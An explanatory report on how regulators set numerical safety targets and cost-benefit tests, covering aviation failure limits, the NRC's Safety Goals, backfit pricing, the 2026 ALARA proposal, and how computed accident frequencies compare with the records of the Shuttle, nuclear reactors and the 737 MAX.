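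One in a billion per flight hour is therefore the limit for a single kind of failure, and a whole aircraft may have a hundred times that risk. If an aircraft has 100 such kinds of failure, each at its limit, a fleet that flies ten million hours a year would lose about one aircraft a year. An aircraft with 1,000 kinds could meet every limit and still have a severe accident once per million hours from its systems alone, which is as often as 1960s aircraft had one from all causes. The FAA introduced the limits to keep flying from becoming more dangerous as aircraft gained critical systems, but a fixed limit for each kind of failure lets the total risk rise with the number of kinds.

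Step 3 contains the value judgement. The JAA thought it "reasonable" that new designs should be no worse than old ones, which treats the accident rate of the time as acceptable. If the same regulators had started from one accident per ten million hours, they would have arrived at one per ten billion. The FAA has kept the Concorde values because it considers the safety record of aircraft in service acceptable, and it says the values are not goals for the accident rate.

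### Severity classes and hidden faults

Less serious failures may happen more often. The FAA's guidance sorts failures into five classes.

| Class | Typical effect | Highest probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
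| Hazardous | Crew may not cope reliably, or a small number of people suffer serious or fatal injuries | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

Each class of failure, from minor to catastrophic, must be 100 times as rare as the one before. The limits are approximate, and for the two most severe classes the FAA may accept a result up to three times the limit.

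An aircraft design must also do more than meet the frequency target. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable engineers calculate it to be, except in rare cases where the FAA agrees that the failure will never actually happen. If experience suggests that a failure can occur, a calculated probability of one in a billion does not make it acceptable. Some hazards have no numerical target. The FAA could not define scenarios for assessing emergency evacuation equipment, so it prescribes design features. Nobody can assess how many errors remain in a program after testing, so the JAA did not apply its probabilities directly to software and relied on standards for how companies develop it.

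The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) revised the underlying rule in August 2024. It added the hazardous class, which European regulators had used for decades, and left the one-in-a-billion figure unchanged. According to AIN's *FAA Updates Cert Requirements for Safety Systems* (2024), the revision was meant to reduce the danger from latent failures, which are faults that nobody notices until something else goes wrong.

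The new limits apply when a hidden fault and one further failure would together be catastrophic. The hidden fault may be present at most 1 time in 1,000. Once it is present, the further failures that would complete the catastrophe may have a total probability of no more than about 1 in 100,000 per flight hour. In one of the FAA's worked examples, the hidden fault has a probability of 4 in 1,000 and the second failure has a probability of 1 in 4 million during a flight. The combined probability is exactly one in a billion, but the design fails because the hidden fault is too common. Under the old approach, a manufacturer could have offset a common hidden fault with a very low estimate for the second failure. Separate limits reduce the harm from an error in either estimate.

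### Reactor safety before the goals

Nuclear regulators could not derive a target from accident records, because power reactors had had so few accidents. In 1956, the US Atomic Energy Commission told Congress that it would reduce the probability of dangerous accidents to "an acceptable minimum", but did not say what probability would be acceptable. Its engineers chose a set of severe accidents, made pessimistic assumptions about each and designed the plant to withstand them.

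F. R. Farmer of the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority suggested a numerical criterion in 1967. According to NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, he related the acceptable frequency of an accident to its consequences, measured by the amount of radioactive iodine-131 released. On a graph of frequency against release, the criterion is a descending line, now known as Farmer's curve, and a plant is acceptable if all its possible accidents fall below the line. If the line kept the expected release constant, an accident that released ten times as much iodine would have to be ten times as rare. British and Dutch regulators later drew similar lines using the number of people killed instead of the amount of iodine released.

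Applying Farmer's criterion meant estimating the frequency of accidents that had never happened. The *Reactor Safety Study*, published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in 1975, provided a method, now called probabilistic risk assessment. The analysts listed events that could start an accident, traced what would happen if each safety system worked or failed, and multiplied the probabilities along each path. For example, if a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years and the emergency cooling fails once in 100 attempts, that path damages the core once in 100,000 years. Adding up all such paths, the study estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. People soon disputed whether such estimates could be trusted.

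After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, both the president's commission on the accident and the NRC's own inquiry recommended that the NRC state its safety philosophy more clearly. The NRC responded with a proposed set of goals in 1982, tried out a revised version for two years from 1983, and issued the final Safety Goals in August 1986.

### A thousandth of the risk people already face

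The Safety Goals begin with the principle that a nuclear plant should add no significant risk to the life or health of any member of the public. The NRC defined this with two numerical limits. The first covers deaths soon after an accident, mostly from intense radiation, among people living within a mile of the plant. Their average risk should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of accidental death that Americans generally face. The second limits the risk that people living within ten miles will die of cancer because of the plant to 0.1% of their risk of dying of cancer from all other causes.

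About 5 in 10,000 Americans a year died in accidents at that time, and about 2 in 1,000 died of cancer. The limits therefore work out as follows:

- early death: 0.1% × 5 in 10,000 = 1 in 2 million per year
- death from cancer: 0.1% × 2 in 1,000 = 1 in 500,000 per year

The NRC chose 0.1% by judgement, and many industry commenters preferred 1%. The NRC argued that people living near a plant would have no special reason for concern if it added only a thousandth to their existing risks, although it did not consider every risk above that level significant. The strictness of the goals also depends on the distance over which risk is averaged. The 1983 version averaged cancer risk over everyone within 50 miles, which would have diluted the much higher risk to people near the plant.

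These are limits on individual risk. The NRC's independent Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards pointed out in 1985 that the cancer goal does not depend on how many people are affected. A plant beside a city can meet the same numerical limits as one beside a village, even though an accident near the city could kill far more people. The NRC also set a qualitative goal for society as a whole, that the risks should be comparable to or lower than those of other ways of generating electricity, but gave it no separate number. It set no goal for contaminated land, and the 1983 version also left out sabotage because the NRC saw no basis for measuring that risk.

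### From a neighbour's risk to a damaged core

Engineers cannot design a pump to meet a limit on a neighbour's cancer risk, so to use the goals, the NRC needed targets for the plant itself. The best known is a core damage frequency of less than 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year.

That figure predates the 0.1% rule, so it was not derived from it. The advisory committee proposed it in 1980, partly because it doubted that anyone could confidently demonstrate a much lower frequency, given earthquakes, sabotage and several things failing at once. The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade association, proposed the same number in 1981 so that accidents as bad as Three Mile Island would happen only once in several decades across all the reactors it expected the industry to build. Two engineers at the reactor company General Atomic associated 1 in 10,000 with an even chance of one accident over the whole American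 nuclear programme, which implies a programme of about 7,000 reactor-years.

The NRC included the figure in its drafts of 1982 and 1983 but dropped it from the final policy. Instead, it said it would pursue "reasonable assurance" that no American plant would suffer severe core damage. A frequency of 1 in 10,000 a year for each reactor would not have provided that assurance, because 100 reactors running for 40 years would have about a 33% chance of at least one accident. In 1990, the commissioners nonetheless brought the figure back as a "very useful subsidiary benchmark" for judging rules on accident prevention.

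They paired it with a target for the containment, the strong building that should keep radioactive material inside if the core melts. In the worst case, it should fail in no more than one core accident in ten. Multiplying the two targets gives the frequency of a serious release:

1 in 10,000 × 1 in 10 = 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year

With two targets, a company can't use excellent protection of the core to excuse a weak containment, or the reverse. By 1998, the NRC was using 1 in 100,000 as its guideline for the large early release frequency, the yearly rate of major releases that happen before people nearby can get away.

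Dividing the health goals by these frequencies gives the highest chance of death per accident that each goal allows. A plant with one large early release in 100,000 years meets the goal for early deaths if each release gives the average person within a mile no more than a 1 in 20 chance of dying. A plant with one damaged core in 10,000 years meets the cancer goal if each accident gives the average person within ten miles no more than a 1 in 50 chance of a fatal cancer. The plant targets can stand in for the health goals only if calculations of how radiation spreads and whom it harms support both conditions.

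The NRC tried for years to set a stricter target. In its 1986 policy, it had suggested that a "large release" should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, but it did not define "large". The staff tried several definitions and concluded in 1993 that any of them would make the target several orders of magnitude stricter than the health goals required. The commissioners then let the staff stop work on it. The target had looked like a modest extra precaution, but it would have overridden the policy it was meant to carry out.

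The NRC uses the goals mainly to judge whether its rules as a whole are strict enough. In 1990, the commissioners decided that risk estimates were still too uncertain to make meeting the goals a condition of a plant's licence. The NRC noted in a 2000 staff paper that the policy had mainly influenced its analysis of backfits, the safety improvements it requires at existing plants. The agency presumes that a plant that follows the rules is safe enough, whatever its estimated core damage frequency.

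### The NRC's new rules

The NRC is now rewriting its regulations under President Trump's May 2025 executive order. In the summer of 2026 it proposed a 553-page reactor licensing rule. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes the rule as possibly the most consequential in a generation. By early September the NRC had nearly finished proposing the new rules, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules*. In October it issued a final rule that makes it easier for companies to reuse a reactor design's earlier authorisation by the Department of Energy or the Department of War.

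Public summaries of these rules mention no change to the Safety Goals, so the 1986 policy appears to stand. The goals may gain influence, because the NRC wants its rules to make more use of risk estimates (gHale, 2026, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*).

Another proposal, which the NRC made in July, would abolish the agency's 50-year-old principle of minimising people's exposure to radiation, according to ABC News' *As Trump boosts nuclear power* (2026). The principle is the American counterpart of ALARP. Without it, a company that met the dose limits would have less reason to reduce exposure further.

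### What each method needs

Van Dantzig's method needs the most information. The analyst has to know how much a disaster would cost, how much each further precaution costs and how much it reduces the probability of disaster. Dutch engineers could use tide records to work out how much an extra metre of dike reduced the chance of a flood. Few other safety measures have a known effect on probability, and without that figure the formula gives no answer, even if everyone agrees on the damage.

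The aviation method needs enough accidents to estimate a rate and divide it among causes. Concorde had no accident record of its own when British regulators set its targets, so they used the record of earlier aircraft. That was reasonable because Concorde would share many systems and hazards with those aircraft. Regulators of a technology without similar predecessors would have no comparable record to use.

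A regulator needs only national death statistics and a chosen fraction to set a limit as the NRC did. An AI regulator could do this now, but nobody has yet shown how to connect a person's risk of death to measurable failures of an AI system, as the NRC did with reactor core damage and containment failure.

The methods also differ in how they account for the size of a disaster. If an accident would do ten times as much damage and kill ten times as many people, Van Dantzig's formula makes the permitted probability ten times smaller. The aviation limit stays at one in a billion, because a failure that kills two people is already in the highest class. The NRC's health goals also stay the same if the extra victims are additional neighbours who each face the same risk as before. A target borrowed from aviation or nuclear power therefore does not account for the number of deaths in disasters that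 could kill millions, and a regulator who wants to include it has to add a separate limit on societal risk.

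## From 1985: how the US nuclear regulator prices a small reduction in risk

The NRC's Safety Goals describe how safe American reactors should be as a group. The agency uses a separate rule, the backfit rule, to decide whether to order a change such as a new pump at a plant that already has a licence. A backfit is a change to a plant's equipment, design or procedures that the agency demands after approving the plant. In 1985, the agency amended the rule so that it can order a backfit only if the change would substantially increase safety and the extra protection justifies the cost.

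The first backfit rule, from 1970, did not mention cost. The D.C. Circuit's *Union of Concerned Scientists, et al., Petitioners v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987) recounts that by the early 1980s the rule had critics on both sides. The president's commission on Three Mile Island complained that it had not made the agency look systematically for improvements at older plants. The head of an NRC task force objected that staff had imposed changes that cost consumers billions of dollars and may sometimes have made plants less safe. The GAO, Congress's auditor, found that people did not agree on what counted as a backfit.

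### Where cost may not count

The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, challenged the 1985 rule in court. It argued that the Atomic Energy Act forbids the NRC from ever considering cost when it decides on a backfit. The court rejected that argument but still struck down the rule.

The judges read the Act as setting two levels of protection. The NRC must ensure "adequate protection" of the public, and it may not consider cost when it decides what is adequate or when it enforces that standard. It may also order safety improvements beyond the adequate level. Because it does not have to order these, it may consider their cost and even use strict cost-benefit analysis.

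The 1985 rule failed because the NRC told the court that it would weigh the cost to companies before making its standard stricter. The agency accepted that no company could use cost as an excuse for missing the existing standard, but the D.C. Circuit held that considering cost when tightening the standard brought cost into the definition of adequate protection. Enforcing a standard regardless of cost is a much weaker commitment if cost already influenced the standard.

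The judges relied partly on a 1973 decision in which the NRC's predecessor reasoned that "a specific nuclear power facility is no safer because it is needed". Fingleton's proposed test for Britain would instead let a company argue that a plant is needed. One of the three American judges declined to join this part of the ruling because the two sides had not disputed it.

The NRC rewrote the rule in 1988, and the same court upheld the new version in July 1989, according to the ELR's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1989). The current text is in the eCFR, the government's online collection of regulations, under *§ 50.109 Backfitting*. The price test does not apply when the agency enforces an existing requirement, ensures adequate protection or redefines what is adequate. If several measures would give adequate protection, the company can ordinarily choose the cheapest.

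Neither the Act nor the court put a number on adequate protection, though it need not mean zero risk. The commissioners must therefore judge which tier a measure belongs to, and that judgement can matter more than any calculation. The $1 billion safeguard fails the price test, so the AI developer would have to buy it only if it were judged necessary for adequate protection.

In the optional tier, the American test is less demanding of companies than the British one. A British company must prove gross disproportion, whereas the NRC must show that a backfit is worth its cost and that the safety gain is substantial. Britain would require a $1,000 valve that prevented $10,000 of expected harm, but the NRC could not order it under the price test if the safety gain was too small.

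### The calculation

For a change that makes an accident rarer, the main benefits are the radiation exposure and property damage it is expected to prevent:

benefit = reduction in accident frequency × (population dose × dollars per person-rem + property damage) × remaining years of operation

The population dose is the sum of the doses that everyone affected would receive, measured in person-rem (a rem is a hundredth of a sievert). If 1,000 people receive 1 rem each, the population dose is 1,000 person-rem, and it is the same if 10,000 people receive a tenth of a rem each. The formula gives these two cases equal weight, on the assumption that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose.

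Suppose a new pump would reduce the frequency of a major release by 1 in 100,000 per year at a plant with 20 years left to run. The release would expose the population to 1 million person-rem and do $10 billion of damage to property. At the NRC's price of $5,200 per person-rem, the benefits are:

- health: 1/100,000 × 1,000,000 × $5,200 × 20 = $1.04 million
- property: 1/100,000 × $10 billion × 20 = $2 million

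The NRC then discounts future benefits. At 3% a year, the total falls from about $3 million to $2.3 million, and at 7% it falls to $1.6 million. A $2 million pump is therefore worth buying at 3% but not at 7%. At 1.5%, the British limit for discounting safety benefits, the total would be $2.6 million.

The NRC counts installation, maintenance and the money a plant loses while shut down for the work as costs. It also considers its own staff time and whether the change would make the plant more complicated and so less safe. The Union of Concerned Scientists objected in 1985 that the rule left out the economic savings from preventing an accident and relied too heavily on probabilistic risk assessment. The court did not decide either complaint because it had already struck down the rule on other grounds.

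### From $1,000 to $5,200

The NRC first set a price for avoiding radiation exposure in 1975, to evaluate equipment that reduces routine emissions from reactors. Published estimates ranged from $10 to $980 per person-rem, and the commissioners found no consensus. They adopted $1,000, slightly above the highest estimate, as an interim measure. The NRC soon applied the figure to decisions about accidents as well. In 1985, the staff reinterpreted it as covering all losses outside the plant, including property, but did not raise it.

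In 1995 the NRC replaced it with a price that covered only health, and began to count property damage separately. It now had a derivation:

dollars per person-rem = value of a statistical life × cancer risk per person-rem

| Year | Value of a statistical life | Risk per person-rem | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | None used | None used | $1,000 |
| 1995 | $3 million | 7.3 in 10,000 | $2,000 |
| 2022 | $9.0 million (2014 dollars) | 5.8 in 10,000 | $5,200 |

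The 1995 calculation gives $2,190, which the agency rounded to $2,000. The 1995 risk figure included an allowance for non-fatal cancers and hereditary disease, while the 2022 figure, from the EPA, covers only deaths from cancer. For the value of a life, the NRC averaged the figures used by the EPA and the Department of Transportation. At 5.8 deaths per 10,000 person-rem, a population dose of about 1,700 person-rem is expected to cause one death, and multiplying that dose by $5,200 per person-rem gives about $9 million.

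Most of the apparent increase since 1975 is inflation. The original $1,000 would be about $4,400 in 2014 dollars, so the real price has risen by less than a fifth. The agency did not adjust the $2,000 price for inflation, and by 2021 it had lost more than 40% of its value, so a safeguard had to prevent more and more radiation to justify the same real cost. Since 2022, the NRC has had a formula for updating the price each year for inflation and income growth. But the regulation on routine emissions still uses the interim $1,000.

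The NRC tells its analysts to test their results with prices 50% lower and higher, from $2,600 to $7,800. The price applies only to small increases in cancer risk spread over a population. The NRC does not use it for deaths that very high doses cause soon after an accident, because the agency considers it wrong to put a money value on any particular person's life.

### Filtered vents after Fukushima

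The 2011 Fukushima accident led to a dispute over how much weight this calculation should carry. Many American reactors have the same kind of containment as the damaged Japanese ones, a small one in which pressure builds up quickly. Operators can relieve it by opening vents. At Fukushima they had great difficulty doing so, and an industry engineer quoted by Power Magazine blamed the delay for the hydrogen explosions that followed.

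In March 2012, the NRC ordered American plants with these containments to have reliable vents. It treated this as a matter of adequate protection, so it did not consider cost. However, the order covered only venting before the core was damaged. After core damage, the gas in the containment would be highly radioactive, and opening the vent would release it over the surrounding area. A filter could trap much of the radioactive material.

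In November 2012, the NRC staff gave the commissioners four options (NRC, 2012): keep the existing order, require vents that would work in a severe accident, require such vents with filters, or set a performance standard and let companies decide how to meet it. The staff estimated that the severe-accident vent would cost $2.0 million per plant and the filtered one $16.1 million, a difference of about $14.1 million. Others estimated that the equipment would cost $30 million or more.

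The staff calculated the benefits with a core damage frequency of 1 in 50,000 per year, and again with one ten times as high, 1 in 5,000. On the lower frequency, the benefits they could quantify did not cover the cost of the filter. A simple break-even calculation shows how much depended on the choice of frequency. At a plant with 25 years left, and without discounting, a filter would have to prevent this much harm in each accident to be worth $14.1 million:

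- at 1 in 50,000 per year: $14.1 million ÷ (1/50,000 × 25) = $28 billion
- at 1 in 5,000 per year: $14.1 million ÷ (1/5,000 × 25) = $2.8 billion

Losses of $28 billion are possible. In 2016, Japan's government estimated that compensation and clean-up outside the Fukushima plant, where three reactors had melted down, would cost about 13.5 trillion yen, or more than $100 billion at the time. But a filter would have prevented only part of that damage, and an American accident might cause less.

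The staff recommended filters anyway, and classified them as a substantial improvement that justified its cost. They argued that a filter adds another layer of protection where the containment is weak, works regardless of how well operators respond, and guards against uncertainty about how a severe accident would develop. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Hearing on Filtered Containment Vents* quotes another of their reasons, that filters offered "the most regulatory certainty and the timeliest implementation".

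The NRC had reasoned this way before. According to its list of past rules, it justified part of its 2011 emergency planning rule with a qualitative argument, although the rule did not change the core damage frequency. The problem is that nobody has set a limit on how large a shortfall qualitative reasons may cover. In effect, the staff apply something like a British disproportion factor, but they choose a new one for each case and never state it.

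In March 2013, a majority of the commissioners rejected the filters and ordered the cheaper severe-accident vents (Beyond Nuclear, 2014). They asked the staff to consider filtering as part of a new rule, which would take longer, and in 2015 they ended that work without requiring filters. Many people saw the 2013 decision as a victory for the industry, and Beyond Nuclear, an anti-nuclear group, accused the agency of protecting struggling companies at the public's expense. But the commissioners could have defended either choice under the backfit rule. The staff's main reason for going beyond the calculation was uncertainty about severe accidents, and the commissioners had no agreed way to decide how much weight to give that uncertainty.

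### A safeguard that failed the sum

Congress can require a safeguard without any price test, as it did for American railways. In September 2008, a commuter train in Los Angeles passed a red signal and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. The next month, Congress required main lines that carry passengers or the most dangerous chemicals to have positive train control, a system that stops or slows a train if the driver fails to.

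The Federal Railroad Administration, which had to write the detailed rule, estimated in January 2010 that the system would cost between $9.5 billion and $13.2 billion over 20 years, depending on the discount rate, and that its safety benefits would be worth between $440 million and $674 million. The costs were about 20 times the benefits. The agency had valued a life at about $6 million, so the system would have broken even only if a life were worth about $120 million and everything else it protected were also worth 20 times as much.

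Even a British disproportion factor of 10 would have allowed the railways to refuse to install the system. The agency issued the rule because the law required it to. The estimates left out possible commercial gains, such as running more trains on the same track, which were disputed but might have narrowed the gap. Congress later postponed the 2015 deadline, and the railways finished installing the system in December 2020.

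One could see the law as an overreaction to a single crash, or as a decision that some accidents are unacceptable when technology exists to prevent them. Cost-benefit analysis can't settle which view is right, but Congress learned from it how much it was asking the railways to pay for each life saved.

### The 2026 proposal to replace a duty with a price

The backfit rule covers changes that the NRC orders, while a separate principle, "as low as is reasonably achievable" (ALARA), covers the radiation that workers and neighbours receive in ordinary operation. Companies must make every reasonable effort to keep doses as far below the legal limits as practical, taking account of cost. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider both ALARA and the model behind it, in which any dose, however small, adds a proportional risk of cancer.

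In July 2026 the NRC proposed to stop requiring companies to make every reasonable effort to reduce doses that are already below the limit. It would still assume that such doses cause some cancers, because it found no scientific agreement on a safe dose. It cited a 2020 analysis which concluded that any threshold would be no higher than 1 rem, well below the limit of 5 rem a year for workers.

Specific duties that begin at set doses would replace the general one. They would include two existing requirements, to train workers who may receive more than 0.1 rem a year and to monitor the individual doses of those who may receive more than 0.5 rem. Kriha, Hill and Craddock (2026) report in *NRC Proposes Overhaul of Radiation Protection Framework* that for the public, whose limit is 0.1 rem a year, a company could ignore expected doses below 0.025 rem and use cost-benefit analysis above that level.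 The NRC gives $5,200 per person-rem as an example of a reasonable cost.

At that price, a company should be willing to spend up to $26,000 to spare one worker a dose of 5 rem, and up to $130 to spare one neighbour a dose of 0.025 rem. But the second figure doesn't measure the total harm to neighbours. If 10,000 of them each received just under 0.025 rem a year, avoiding their combined dose would be worth nearly $1.3 million a year, and the company would not have to consider it. The NRC expects real doses to be far lower.

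The $5,200 price is also in 2014 dollars. Inflation alone would raise it to about $7,000 today, so a company that used the unadjusted figure would spend too little on safety.

The case for the change is that people now ignore the word "reasonably". The NRC argues that companies feel obliged to use any available means of reducing a dose, however small the reduction, partly because they fear enforcement. *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the American Nuclear Society, a professional body, has made the same complaint. Excessive caution can also be dangerous. In *Nuclear regulators want to eliminate a foundational safety principal* (McDermott, 2026), Kathryn Higley, president of the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements, gives the example of a worker in full protective equipment and a respirator, who moves more slowly and may suffer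 more from heat than from a low dose of radiation.

The NRC's evidence on spending is weaker. The NRC points out that companies generally spend much more than its own price to avoid each person-rem, but this does not prove that ALARA forces them to waste money. In 2022 the NRC had explained the spending as a sensible response to labour costs. Workers with rare skills are expensive to replace when they approach their dose limits, so reducing doses saves money as well as protecting health.

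The expected savings are small too. The NRC estimates them at about $9.5 million a year for industry and almost $1 million for federal and state regulators. At $5,200 per person-rem, about 2,000 person-rem of extra exposure a year would offset these savings, and would cause roughly one expected death a year.

The main dispute is over whether exposure would rise. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, told reporters that the agency was "just removing the ambiguity" and that the dose limits would stay the same. Companies would still have reasons to keep doses low, because work in higher-radiation areas requires extra surveys and restricted access. They could also keep their present programmes, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026).

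Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists replied that parts of the proposal would allow higher doses in some cases. For example, the threshold for radioactive emissions would rise from 0.01 to 0.025 rem a year. Lyman would improve ALARA rather than abolish it, because it already allows companies to weigh costs. The NRC took much the same position in 2021, when it rejected petitions to drop ALARA and explained that the principle did not require the lowest possible dose.

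Higley was concerned about the dose limit for workers. The International Commission on Radiological Protection recommends an average of no more than 2 rem a year, while the American limit is 5. The NRC had decided not to match the lower figure partly because workers' doses were already below it, and ALARA had helped to keep them low. If the agency removes the ALARA duty, it also weakens its reason for keeping the higher limit.

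More than 550 people joined the NRC's public meeting in August, where some complained about the short comment period. The agency refused to extend it, saying a delay would compromise its ability to carry out the president's order, according to Nuclear News' *NRC holds public meeting for proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026). Comments closed on 31 August. The NRC had said in July that it expected to finish the rule in the coming months, but there were no reports of a final version by early December 2026, so the ALARA duty appears to remain in force for the companies and hospitals the NRC regulates. The Department of Energy, which oversees its own reactors, has already dropped it.

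## From 1986: how far computed accident frequencies can be trusted

The dispute over filtered vents depended on whether a reactor core melts once in 50,000 years or once in 5,000, which had to be estimated because nobody could wait long enough to observe it. Most of the targets and spending tests described so far rely on similar estimates. In a few industries, enough accidents have now happened to compare the estimates with actual accident rates.

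### Two lost shuttles

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman, in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the official report, found that NASA's engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while its managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose one. (A NASA official later gave the pre-*Challenger* estimate as 1 in 10,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*.)

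The shuttles flew 135 times before the programme ended in 2011, and NASA lost two of them, *Challenger* and *Columbia*, a rate of one loss in every 68 flights. If the true risk per flight had been 1 in 100,000, the chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million, compared with 39% if the risk had been 1 in 100.

A range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 launches of solid-fuel rockets, and Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a reasonable estimate of the failure rate for mature designs. NASA officials set this record aside because the Shuttle carried people, which they said made its chance of success "necessarily very close to 1.0", and so they used the reliability they needed as their estimate.

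Officials also drew the wrong lesson from successful flights. On some of them, hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the booster rockets. In one case the erosion reached a third of the depth at which a seal had failed in a test, and they called this a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that the seals were not supposed to erode at all, so any erosion meant the design had already failed.

A careful probabilistic risk assessment would have come much closer to the actual risk than the managers did, but its estimate would still have been too low. In *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014) took NASA's risk model from late in the Shuttle program and removed what the agency had learned from the two accidents. The actual risk was about five times what such an assessment could have found just before *Challenger*'s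 last flight, and still about three times before the 87th flight.

The risk also fell unevenly with experience. Hamlin (2011) calculated in *Shuttle Risk Progression* that it barely fell over the first 25 flights and dropped significantly only after events such as the two losses had revealed the main dangers. When NASA stopped using Freon to apply the foam on the fuel tank, more debris struck the shuttle and the total risk rose by about 80%.

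### How many cores have melted

By the end of 2012, the world's power reactors had run for 15,247 reactor-years. At the target rate of one core damage accident in 10,000 reactor-years, there should have been about 1.5 accidents. Sources differ on how many there were. The World Nuclear Association's *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors* recognises three major accidents: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) adds three partial meltdowns at commercial reactors in France and East Germany, and separately counts each of the three reactors that melted at Fukushima.

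| What counts as an accident | Number | Observed rate per reactor-year | Chance of at least this many at the target rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three major accidents | 3 | 1 in 5,082 | 20% |
| Adding the partial meltdowns | 6 | 1 in 2,541 | 0.5% |
| Counting each Fukushima reactor | 8 | 1 in 1,906 | 0.02% |

Bad luck could explain the record on the narrowest count, but almost certainly not on the other two. Raju counts the Fukushima reactors separately because each contributed its own years to the total, which is right for an average rate per reactor. But the last column assumes that accidents are independent, and a single tsunami caused all three meltdowns, so the middle row is the fairer test.

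All these reactors started up before the NRC adopted 1 in 10,000 as a benchmark in 1990, so the record doesn't show that a plant built to meet the benchmark would miss it. Sources also disagree about whether reactors have become safer since. Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* counts ten core damage events in 19,000 reactor-years, including some at experimental reactors, but argues that the present risk is much lower because most of the events happened in the industry's early years. It cites estimates from the early 2000s of one event in 20,000 to 50,000 reactor-years, but these are computed rates, so they can't confirm that such calculations are reliable. Rose and Sweeting (2016) put the rate of core melts at 1 in 3,704 reactor-years and found little or no sign that the industry had learned from its accidents, though a real improvement would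 be hard to detect with so few accidents.

The *Reactor Safety Study*'s figure of one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years can be checked more directly. Benjamin and colleagues compare it with the three core melts that occurred in about 15,000 reactor-years, which is four times the predicted rate. Two of the three occurred within the first 4,000 reactor-years, ten times the predicted rate. The NRC had announced in 1978 that it no longer considered the study's overall risk figures reliable.

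Calculations of accident frequency often go wrong because they treat failures as independent when a single event can cause them all. Fukushima had 13 backup diesel generators, and the tsunami disabled 12 of them at once. If each had a 1 in 10 chance of failing in a given year, independently of the rest, the chance of exactly 12 failing that year would be about 1 in 85 billion.

Raju also tests the accident frequencies that makers give for new designs, such as one core damage accident in 1.4 million reactor-years for the French EPR. He concludes that these frequencies are almost certainly too low, even if reactors have steadily become safer. However, he assumes that safety has improved at most 50-fold since the first commercial plants. That largely guarantees his conclusion, because the EPR would have to be about 740 times as safe as the historical average to match its stated frequency. Accidents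 at old reactors are a good reason to doubt the method used to compute these frequencies, but they can't directly refute a figure for a new reactor.

Even for similar plants, the computed accident frequency depends on who calculates it. Narukawa, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Japanese Nuclear Power Plants “So Safe”?*, compared 11 Japanese reactors with American ones of the same generation, counting only accidents that start inside a running plant. The computed core damage frequency averaged about 1 in 400,000 in Japan and 1 in 42,000 in the United States. Extra safety equipment could explain a factor of about two. Most of the rest seems to come from modelling choices, including lower assumed failure rates for some pumps and generators. A regulator with a limit of 1 in 100,000 would pass the average Japanese plant and reject the average American one, even if they were equally safe.

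### The 737 MAX and the airline record

In aviation, engineers have to rate the severity of a failure before they know how rare it must be. The Boeing 737 MAX's MCAS software could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor's readings. Boeing rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", assuming that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. A major failure is allowed to happen 10,000 times as often as a catastrophic one. The rating also spared Boeing the more detailed failure analysis that a more severe rating would have required.

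Faulty sensor readings triggered the software on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Neither crew regained control, and 346 people died. Had Boeing rated the failure as catastrophic, the rule against single points of failure would have prohibited a design that relied on one sensor. The decisive mistake was Boeing's judgement about how pilots behave, which it made before using any frequencies in the analysis.

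Airlines have nonetheless become far safer during the decades in which regulators have used these methods. Researchers at MIT estimate that a passenger's risk of dying on a flight fell from about 1 in 350,000 in 1968–77 to about 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–22. Frequency targets account for only part of this improvement, alongside better engines, training, collision warnings and the investigation of every serious accident. Airlines make tens of millions of flights a year, so accidents soon reveal a wrong assumption. They exposed the one about MCAS after less than two years of service. Reactor operators wait decades for accidents to reveal such errors, and nobody could correct an error revealed by an accident that killed everyone.

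### What testing can establish

An obvious alternative to calculating a failure rate is to run the system and count failures. This works well for moderate rates and hopelessly for very small ones. If a system fails at a constant rate *λ* per hour, the chance that it survives *n* hours without failing is e^(−*λn*). To be 95% confident that the rate is below some value, the tester needs enough failure-free hours that a system with that rate would have had only a 5% chance of surviving them. Setting e^(−*λn*) equal to 0.05 gives

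upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3/*n*

Showing that a failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 per hour takes 3,000 hours without a failure, or about four months. Showing that it is below one in a billion takes 3 billion hours, or 342,000 years. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 1,000 years to fly that many hours. NASA's 24 successful shuttle flights before *Challenger* could rule out only a failure risk above about 1 in 8 per flight.

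Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini argued in 1993 that someone who starts with no particular view of a program's failure rate, and sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing, should give it only a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without failing.

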